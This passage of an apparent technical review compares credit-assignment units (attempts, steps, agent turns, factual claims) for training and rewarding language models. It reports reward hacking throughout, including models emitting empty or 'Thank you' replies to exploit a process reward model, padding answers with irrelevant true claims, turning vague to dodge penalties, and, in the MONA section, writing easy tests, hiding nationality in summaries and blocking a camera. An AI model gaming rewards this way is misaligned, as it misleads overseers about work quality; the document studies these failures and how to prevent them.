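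Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the TIPS judge's feedback on 60 solutions. The judge located the first error correctly in 47 solutions and also explained it correctly in 38 of those. In the other nine, it identified the right step but gave a wrong or inadequate explanation. The annotators checked the model that scored 77.7 points, not the stronger one.

Better error detection again barely improved best-of-N accuracy. TIPS raised the stronger judge's *ProcessBench* score by 24.9 points but its accuracy in choosing among eight solutions only from 72.8% to 73.3%. A developer who measured only best-of-N accuracy would have seen almost no benefit from the training.

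Results on agent tasks varied. For one eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy at finding the first bad action rose by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but fell by 3.2 points on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Fan and colleagues suggest starting with a model that already reasons well step by step, and stopping training when its verdicts no longer improve and its responses begin to shorten. In their experiments, this method reduced the damage when step judgements got worse while verdicts kept improving, and it requires no step labels.

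## Training experiments: rewarding whole attempts, turns or steps

A reward model that finds errors well in a fixed test can still work poorly in training. The model being trained keeps producing new kinds of responses and repeats the ones that score well, so it tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers have therefore also compared label units by training the models that write the solutions, with a separate reward for each whole attempt, segment, turn or step.

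### One score for every token

GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, is the usual baseline for rewarding whole attempts. Suppose it samples four answers to a question and only one is right. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.25 from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of 0.43, so every token in the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the wrong answers gets −0.58.

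The original version also averages over the tokens in each answer. If the right answer has 200 tokens, each of them gets 1.73 / 200, or about +0.0087. Each token of a wrong answer gets −0.0058 if the answer has 100 tokens but only −0.0014 if it has 400. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, even though both get the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this length bias.

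### Estimating each step's value from rollouts

GRPO is a simplified form of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is designed to give each token its own credit. PPO trains a second model, called a value network, to predict the chance of success from each point in the text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) checked these predictions against 256 rollouts from each step. For most of the training run, the value network picked the best of five possible next steps only slightly more often than chance. PPO assigns credit to much smaller units than GRPO does, but its labels are poor, which could explain why GRPO does well without any step-level credit.

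VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with rollouts. The current model continues the solution nine times from each step, and the change in success rate over a step becomes the advantage for every token in that step. The researchers kept everything else the same, including settings they had tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the quality of credit assignment.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and three other methods, allowing each method 64 attempts per question. VinePPO was the most accurate in every case, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. Each VinePPO training step took much longer, but it needed fewer steps.

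| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply that VinePPO is about 1.9 times as fast as PPO, not 3.0 times, but it is faster either way.

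The comparison with GRPO is less complete. The limit of 64 attempts per question excludes VinePPO's extra rollouts, about 90 for a ten-step solution, and the reported timings compare VinePPO only with PPO. We therefore don't know how well GRPO would have done if it had used as much computing time as VinePPO, with larger groups or more questions.

VinePPO scores a step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, not by whether the step is correct. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The model proposed to work out f(4), when it needed the x for which f(x) = 4. That step rightly got −0.6. In another solution, the model correctly rewrote a sum as (4 + 3c)/7 + 14/7 and then combined the fractions. These routine steps got −0.3 and +0.4. With nine rollouts per step and a chance of success near 50%, the standard error of such a difference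 is about 0.24, so both scores could easily be noise. This kind of error averages out over many attempts, and accuracy improved as the number of rollouts increased from one to three and then to nine.

The unit need not be a meaningful step. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, cut solutions after a set number of low-probability tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. The model is least certain at these tokens, so the chance of success is more likely to change there. On GSM8K, their method was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO. For longer solutions, they arranged the attempts as a branching tree to reduce the computation needed for rollouts, and beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH problems with limits of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The method can also restrict updates to the low-probability tokens, so the smaller unit may not account for the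 whole gain.

### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

A trained PRM can score steps without rollouts, but a model can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used its scores as rewards. They found that how an algorithm combines the scores can determine whether training works.

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the lowest step reward in the solution to the step that earned it and every step before it, and gave later steps zero. The table shows the credit under both rules for an invented solution, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

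| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Outlines a plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Continues from the wrong value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores makes training reinforce the opening steps of this failed solution and discourage the attempt to calculate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to write introductory thoughts without ever solving the problem. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, compared with 39.5% before training. Using the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps. This fits the theoretical objection to adding correctness scores when every step must be right.

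Two other kinds of reward hacking occurred, in which the model raised its reward without doing the task better. In one, a baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the model wrote everything as a single very long step, which left no separate steps to score. The other happened even with the minimum. At step 270 of a run that used only PRM scores, rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually had this problem.

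A label on the final answer shows whether the response solves the problem, which the PRM missed. Cheng and colleagues therefore added final-answer rewards for a tenth of the training problems. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests.

| Model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
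| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Outcome-only training roughly matched training on step scores alone for the two maths models. The results are for each model's best saved version, so the step-score figures leave out the later collapse. Combining the two rewards worked best for all three models, but its five-point lead over outcome-only training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on a 40-question competition test, where the model got 33 right with combined rewards and 24 with outcome rewards alone. Without that test, the lead falls to 0.6 points, while the leads for the other two models remain about 3.5 points.

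Step scores mainly reduced the number of training steps needed. Runs that used them reached the accuracy of outcome-only training on MATH in about 30% as many training steps. This figure does not include the compute used to run the PRM or the human labeling used to train it.

Final-answer labels can also reward bad responses. In a run that combined final-answer rewards with step scores and gave the step scores double weight, the model started writing long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

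### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, limit the PRM more strictly, using its step scores only when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO has nothing to compare. If some attempts pass and others fail, their method is ordinary GRPO. If all pass, it makes no reward-based update. Groups with no pass are common. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH training problems at the start and 39.9% after one pass through the data.

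When every attempt fails, each step's credit is the sum of the PRM scores from that step onwards. The method then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried the step scores without the restriction, and a version that multiplies the step scores into one reward for the whole attempt. Comparing all the versions helps separate the effect of the unit of credit from the effect of when the PRM is used. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six maths tests.

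| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One PRM score per attempt, always | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per attempt, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| PRM scores for each step, always | 21.7 |
| PRM scores for each step, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting when the PRM was used mattered more than whether it scored steps or whole attempts. When the PRM was always used, scoring each step worked far better than scoring each attempt. When it was used only for groups in which no attempt passed, the advantage of scoring steps shrank to about one point.

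VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 points on this model and by 1.6 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. The abstract describes these gains as about 20% and 12%, the averages of the relative improvements on each test. For the smaller model, most of the 20% comes from AMC, a competition test where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Outcome-only training with Dr. GRPO, which removes the length bias, did about as well as VeriGate. On the five tests other than AMC, Dr. GRPO averaged 28.8 and VeriGate 27.8. Agrawal and colleagues did not report Dr. GRPO results for the larger model.

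The paper gives no training times, but the PRM has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the model it helped train in the smaller experiment.

In a separate test on hard problems, training on an attempt-level PRM score led to reward hacking. The PRM used in training gave the resulting model's responses an average score of 0.51, but a different PRM gave them only 0.03. VeriGate's responses scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Better reasoning should score well on both PRMs, so VeriGate seems to have exploited its PRM less. However, both models answered correctly in under 2% of attempts.

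Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the sums in a group by the same amount has no effect on VeriGate, so training doesn't reward a habit that does this. But a habit that raises every step's score equally raises the sums by different amounts. If a favoured phrase adds 0.1 to each step's score in a ten-step solution, the first step's sum rises by 1.0 and the last step's by 0.1. Training could still reward the phrase, especially early in long solutions, so the proof rules out only some kinds of reward hacking.

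### Weighting the whole answer

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 algorithm, corrects a different mismatch. It keeps a single reward for the whole answer but changes how GRPO weights the tokens when applying that reward.

Developers need the weights because they usually make several updates from one batch of answers, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. GRPO compensates by multiplying each token's update by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its original one. It also limits how far each token's probability can move. With a typical limit of 20%, a token in a well-rewarded answer stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2.

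GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. If ρₜ is the ratio for token t and the answer has T tokens, then, as *HISPO* (2026) sets out, every token gets the weight

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T)

Suppose a well-rewarded answer has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 1.0. GRPO ignores the first token because its ratio is over the limit, and gives the others weights of 0.8 and 1.0. GSPO gives all three tokens a weight of 1.06 and applies its limit to that number, so it keeps or drops the whole answer.

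*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the probability ratio for a whole response naturally matches a reward on a whole response, because it measures how far that response has moved from what the current model would write. Strictly, that argument supports using the full product of the token ratios, but GSPO uses the T-th root of that product, where T is the number of tokens. The full product is unusable for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, while GSPO's weight is 1.01. The root makes the weights less variable and keeps answers of different lengths comparable, as *Glasseek* (2026) explains, but it also makes GSPO's correction only approximate.

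GSPO may not need its weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test that removed them but kept the limit on whole answers. The test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. GSPO's designers particularly wanted to make training more stable for such models. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from limiting updates by answer instead of by token.

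GSPO still gives a wrong step in a successful solution the same credit as a right one. But the unit for weighting and the unit for credit are separate choices. *Glasseek* describes a variant, GSPO-token, in which each token can have its own advantage, so a developer could combine whole-answer weights with step-level credit. If every token has the same advantage, the variant gives the same results as ordinary GSPO.

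### Giving credit for an agent's turns

For agents, a natural unit is the turn, meaning one complete model response and whatever the environment returns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one bad command at turn 3 ruins such an attempt, a reward for the whole episode penalises the other 63 turns as much as the bad one.

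Rollouts are harder to use for agent tasks than for maths. To restart an attempt from turn 30, a developer has to restore the files, web pages or database as they were at that moment, not just repeat the conversation text. Zhang also shows that logs alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped. Suppose an agent retries a request only when the server is in some state that the log doesn't record, and every attempt succeeds. Retries could be necessary in that state and pointless otherwise, or unnecessary in that state and harmful otherwise. The log is consistent with both, and more logs of the same kind would not settle the question.

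Of the experiments Zhang describes, Turn-PPO comes closest to changing only the unit that receives credit. It uses PPO but treats each turn as a single action, with one advantage and one probability ratio. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it was more stable than ordinary PPO and reached better final results. Turn-PPO credits a turn by how the expected reward changes, so it doesn't need a definition of a correct turn.

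A 2025 experiment by Wei and colleagues, also in Zhang's survey, did need a definition, and used a different one for each type of turn. A program checked turns with verifiable results, such as database queries or calculations, and a language model judged plans and messages. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The comparison supports matching the source of a label to the type of action, which is a separate question from how large the labelled unit should be.

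In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They counted a step as correct if its reasoning was valid and the retrieved documents supported it. A larger language model labelled the steps of 31,728 attempts by this rule, and the researchers trained a PRM on the labels. Unlike the labellers of PRM800K, the larger model kept labelling steps after the first error, because an agent can recover from a bad search by trying another.

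The researchers then built a tree of possible next steps for each training question and trained the model to prefer the better branches. They ranked the branches by the quality of the answers they led to, plus a bonus if the PRM rated the step as good. In a control experiment, they ranked the branches by answer quality alone. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over five sets of questions. Search-R1 is an earlier method that rewards only the final answer.

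| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 32.0% |
| PRO-Step without the PRM | 32.7% |
| PRO-Step | 34.5% |

The PRM therefore added 1.8 points. PRO-Step needed about 5,000 training questions, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1. But the control also used few questions and slightly outperformed Search-R1, so most of that reduction probably comes from the tree search, not the step labels. Search-R1 scored slightly higher than PRO-Step on two of the five sets. These scores measure only final answers, not whether the trained model relied less on unsupported steps, which was the reason for labelling steps.

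### Approving steps instead of rewarding their results

Developers may also want to supervise steps for safety, even if this doesn't make a model more accurate. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that people should build AI systems from steps that humans can understand, and should supervise those steps directly. They pointed out that for tasks such as long-range forecasting, the outcome may not be known for years, so there is nothing to train on. They also warned that a system trained on measured outcomes may learn to game the measurement, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

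Their argument was conceptual, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related idea in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *MONA* addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action lets an agent collect undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards, the credit for step t is

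rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA removes all the later terms and adds an approval score:

rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

An overseer gives the approval by judging whether action aₜ looks like a good idea in situation sₜ. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer can consider the action's likely consequences, but the score does not depend on what actually happens next. An action that sets up a later hack therefore does not score higher if the hack succeeds.

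Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

| Task | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded if it passes them | Write tests that are too easy |
| A language model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary and is rewarded for matching decisions biased by nationality | Hide the nationality in the summary |
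| An agent in a small grid should push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box, then push in more boxes |

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the hack in all three tasks, and MONA led to it in none of them. MONA also didn't require the overseer to recognise the hack. In the test-writing task, for example, the overseer only had to prefer thorough tests. Easy tests would have earned more reward at the next step, but that later reward no longer affected how the model wrote tests.

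MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it gives up the part that comes from hacking. It may also give up legitimate gains. If a useful action looks pointless to the overseer, MONA will discourage it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can discover its value from the results. The experiments used two-step language tasks and a small grid, so they show that the mechanism works but not how much performance it would lose in long, realistic tasks. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step.

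Using a smaller label unit doesn't provide this protection by itself. VinePPO scores each step, but it calculates the scores from later results. If it trained the agent in the camera task, blocking the camera would get a positive advantage, because more reward usually follows. VinePPO's more precise credit could even help the agent learn the hack faster than GRPO would. A PRM trained on rollout labels has the same weakness, because its step scores estimate later success. To remove the incentive, the step labels must come from someone's judgement of the step itself. Such labels take more work than checking results, and they are only as good as that person's foresight.

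## Experiments on long answers: judging the document or each claim

A false claim in a biography usually leaves the other claims intact, unlike a wrong step in a proof, which can invalidate everything after it. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and gets only the birthplace wrong. A strict verdict on the whole answer must be "false", which mislabels the nine true claims. An answer with one true claim and nine false ones gets the same verdict, although its precision, the share of claims that are true, is 10% rather than 90%.

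Strict verdicts also become less useful as answers get longer. If each of a model's claims is 95% likely to be true, only 17% of its 35-claim answers would contain no errors, by the same calculation as for ten-step solutions.

### Counting facts in biographies

In 2023, *FActScore* introduced a way to score long answers by claim-level precision, the share of their claims that a source supports. Annotators split biographies written by three commercial systems into atomic facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts on average, of which Wikipedia supported 58%. Even single sentences were often too coarse to judge as a whole, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

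Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Annotators in the physics audit agreed far less often on where the first wrong step was, so facts in biographies seem to be easier to label consistently than steps of reasoning. Labelling each fact separately also showed that facts later in a biography were less accurate, which a single label for the whole text could not have shown.

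The measure gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and the published human scores count such facts against the system. Automatic versions usually check only whether a source supports each claim. When developers use these versions as rewards, the model isn't penalized for claims that are supported but irrelevant.

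### Placing rewards on sentences

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave a model rewards at the end of each segment of its answer instead of one reward at the end. The reward at token t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − penalty

Here Rₖ is a reward model for one type of error, wₖ is its weight, and Tⱼᵏ is the last token of segment j. The function 1(·) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each segment's reward goes to its last token. The penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

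Their first experiment trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic detector that scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the whole output. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score, or negative if it raised the score. If toxicity is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. They add up to −0.55, while the single reward is 0.45. The two totals differ by 1 for every output, so the experiment isolates the effect of where the reward is placed.

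| | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell faster with sentence rewards. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so the placement of rewards mattered even in very short texts. But the same detector provided both the rewards and the test scores, so the models may have partly learned the detector's quirks.

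In the second experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, the model answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, marked sentences with factual errors, and labeled missing information for the answer as a whole. Wu and colleagues chose these units after finding that annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

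The same annotators also chose between pairs of whole answers, which took about as long. A reward model trained on those choices predicted people's preferences only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that compared answers on completeness alone. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, annotators preferred the model trained with separate rewards on 61 and the model trained on overall preferences on 49, with 90 ties. That gap could easily be due to chance. The result on completeness alone was clearer, at 39 to 19. This experiment changed the types of feedback as well as the label unit, so it is weaker evidence about the unit than the toxicity test.

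Removing each of the three reward models caused a different problem. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became about 76% longer. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly but invented more information.

### What each formula pays for

More recent methods split the answer into claims automatically, check each one, and turn the counts into a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use

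F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that web search results support. The first term is approximately precision, the second rewards detail, and B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 if it does not. Badly formatted answers get −1. The main version of the method sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, instead charge a fixed cost for each claim:

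Σₖ (zₖ − ε)

Here zₖ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is 0.6, so a true claim scores 0.4 and a false one scores −0.6. The whole answer gets −1 if it fails a check on its format, relevance, verifiability or consistency with the model's reasoning.

The table applies these formulas to an answer with nine true claims out of ten. The first row gives its reward, and the other rows show how three changes would affect it. The figures leave out the μB term and assume that the answer still passes Liu and Wang's checks. The columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

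| | Precision | Chen and colleagues, λ = 0 | Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.1 | Liu and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.900 | 0.818 | 1.048 | 3.0 |
| Add a true but irrelevant claim | +0.009 | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.4 |
| Add a claim that is 70% likely to be true | −0.018 | −0.010 | −0.003 | +0.1 |
| Keep only five claims, all true | +0.100 | +0.015 | −0.036 | −1.0 |

The irrelevant claim raises the score under every formula, so preventing filler depends on the relevance checks. Both methods assess relevance for the answer as a whole, and one stray claim may not change the result. Even a failed comparison in Chen and colleagues' method subtracts only 0.1. For the answer in the table, 14 irrelevant true claims would offset that penalty. If only five of the original ten claims were true, three would be enough. Models that know little about the subject can therefore gain the most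 by adding true claims about something else.

The formulas treat doubtful claims differently. When λ is 0, Chen and colleagues' reward favours adding a claim if its chance of being true is higher than F / (T + 1). That threshold is 82% for the answer in the table but 45% for an answer with only five true claims, so the reward permits more guessing in worse answers. Liu and Wang's threshold is always 60%.

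Saying less can also raise the reward. With λ at 0, cutting the answer to five true claims slightly raises Chen and colleagues' reward, though a larger detail term reverses this. Under Liu and Wang's formula, removing a true claim lowers the reward by 0.4. But an answer with four true claims out of ten gets −2, so the model would get a higher reward by failing a check, which gives −1.

### Results of the claim-based rewards

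Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the three terms. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
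| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show why claim labels are not enough. Precision and detail both rose while the answers became less helpful, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, the model wrote that Leon Wildes was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed facts about immigration law. Adding a small reward based on comparing whole answers largely fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

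Liu and Wang's model also states its confidence in each claim and leaves out those below 80%. With the full method, 65.9% of its claims in biographies were correct, compared with 45.7% for the original model. Most of that gain came from training the model to give accurate confidence estimates, which had already brought the figure to 64.7%. The claim reward added the other 1.2 points, and it added 0.4 and 1.9 points on two other sets of questions.

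They also varied ε, the penalty per claim. At ε = 1, a true claim adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts 1, so making claims cannot increase the reward. The model did become more conservative and covered fewer facts. The best trade-off between accuracy and coverage was at ε = 0.6.

Another way to discourage short answers is to specify what a full answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked their claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the supported ones. Their reward combines

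recall = C / (C + X + M) and checklist precision = C / (C + X)

with the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims. C is the number of checklist facts that the answer states correctly, X the number it contradicts, and M the number it omits. An irrelevant claim does not improve recall, although it can still raise the average truthfulness score.

When Li and colleagues used only the truthfulness score, precision on one set of questions rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. The combined reward gave 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already state, so it cannot reward the model for learning new ones.

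### One number for many claims

These three methods check claims separately but combine the results into one reward for the answer. Suppose a group contains two answers, one with nine true claims out of ten and one with five. Under Chen and colleagues' formula with λ at 0, the answers' rewards are 0.82 and 0.45. Subtracting the average gives every token in the first answer +0.18, including those in its false claim, and every token in the second −0.18, including those in its five true claims. The reward is finer than a pass or fail label, but the granularity mismatch in training remains.

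Liu and Wang apply the reward only to the tokens that state claims, not to those that state confidence, but all the claims in an answer still get the same reward. Wu and colleagues instead use reward models that locate the errors within an answer. With their weight of 0.5 for factuality, a false sentence gets −0.5 and a correct one +0.5, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

Credit for a false claim in a good answer can average out over many attempts at the same question, as it does for independent reasoning steps. But the reward for filler persists across attempts, because the formula rewards all true claims, even irrelevant ones.

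### Five methods on the same model

Published gains are hard to compare because each method used its own model, data and measure. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported an attempt to reproduce five methods, including Chen and colleagues' reward, which it calls FactGRPO. None of the original experiments reproduced in full. The researchers then trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and tested the resulting models on biographies, general factual instructions and two sets of short questions.

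The table shows the biography results. Relevant precision counts a supported claim only if a language model also judged it relevant to the question.

| Method | Claims per answer | Precision | Relevant precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
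| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because it made almost no claims. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to three. Apart from that artefact, the only significant improvement in the long answers was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after the researchers removed irrelevant claims.

The reproduction does not refute Chen and colleagues' results, because it ran FactGRPO for only about a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters. Chen and colleagues had raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%, and a short run could easily miss most of such a gain.

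The evidence about what the reward favors depends less on the length of training. The average FactGRPO reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93, the score for 13 supported claims out of 13. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple, and this answer scored 0.84. These examples came from a first run that omitted the relevance term, but the model behaved much the same in a second run with the full reward.

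The untrained model also wrote filler, and counting only relevant claims lowered its precision on biographies more than it lowered FactGRPO's. The reproduction therefore shows that filler can raise the reward, but it does not show that this short training run made filler more common.

The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The scores often conflicted, and the researchers concluded that the rewards favored length, format or brevity instead of factuality. FactGRPO's reward gave its own model's answers higher scores only because the other models' answers failed its format check. FAITH's reward accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer, which could encourage short answers. But its model was already writing three-word biographies in the supervised stage, so short training examples are a more direct explanation for the brevity. KnowRL and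 FAITH compute their rewards on short questions with known answers, so their failures on biographies are not evidence against claim labels.

Errors by the automatic checker add uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. A reward based on this checker would often penalise true claims. The relevance judge made similar errors, so the true amount of filler is probably lower than the table shows.

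### Avoiding false claims by being vague

A model can also avoid false claims by making its claims less specific. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, observed this in models that describe another model's internal activity in words. These descriptions often contained invented details, so the researchers penalised false claims throughout training. The descriptions then contained fewer false claims, apparently because they became vaguer and more hedged.

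One source text announced a Korean language event and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary model wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The model trained with penalties described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

Liu and Wang's formula would favour the same change. If a model is 50% sure of the university, naming it has an expected reward of −0.1, while writing "a university" with 99% confidence has an expected reward of +0.39. The vaguer answer is sometimes better, since a model that does not know the university should not name one. But the formula gives every true claim the same reward of 0.4, however specific it is, so even a model that is 95% sure of the name has a higher expected reward if it writes "a university".

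Bazzani and Mossing largely avoided the problem by penalising false claims only in the last 50 of 550 training iterations. In that phase, they also told the judge to give almost no credit for true but empty statements. The descriptions' vagueness score rose from 3.2 to 3.6, and their claims became substantially more accurate.

### Where one claim ends

All of these methods need a rule for dividing text into claims, and researchers disagree about the rule. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, worth verifying, and understandable without its context. In practice, these requirements still allow many ways to split a text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 depending on the splitting method. In its example, a sentence saying that a woman was a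 medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986 could be one claim, or three about the medal, the event and the date.

Suppose only the date in the sentence is wrong, and the rest of the answer contains nine true claims. Precision is 90% if the sentence counts as one claim and 91.7% if it counts as three. Under Liu and Wang's formula, the sentence lowers the reward by 0.6 as one claim but raises it by 0.2 as three. Their model writes its own list of claims, so it could increase its reward by splitting true statements more finely without adding any information.

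*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same biographies and got different precision scores. The method it rated best gave lower precision than most of the others, so a high score may partly reflect poor splitting. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, since the splitter must have introduced it. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for missing content by estimating whether the claims together cover everything in the original text.

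Even a single method can be inconsistent. In the 2026 reproduction, two runs of the same scoring pipeline returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The pipeline also counted bare song titles as supported claims, and counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two facts about the same woman. Random differences between runs should average out over many answers, but a tendency to count repetitions as new facts would not, because a model can learn to repeat itself.

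Splitting can also remove the context a checker needs. One of Liu and Wang's examples is the claim "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table." Without the question, which listed hydrogen, lithium and boron, a checker can't tell which series the claim refers to. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared units ranging from whole documents to parts of sentences and found that finer splitting did not always help.

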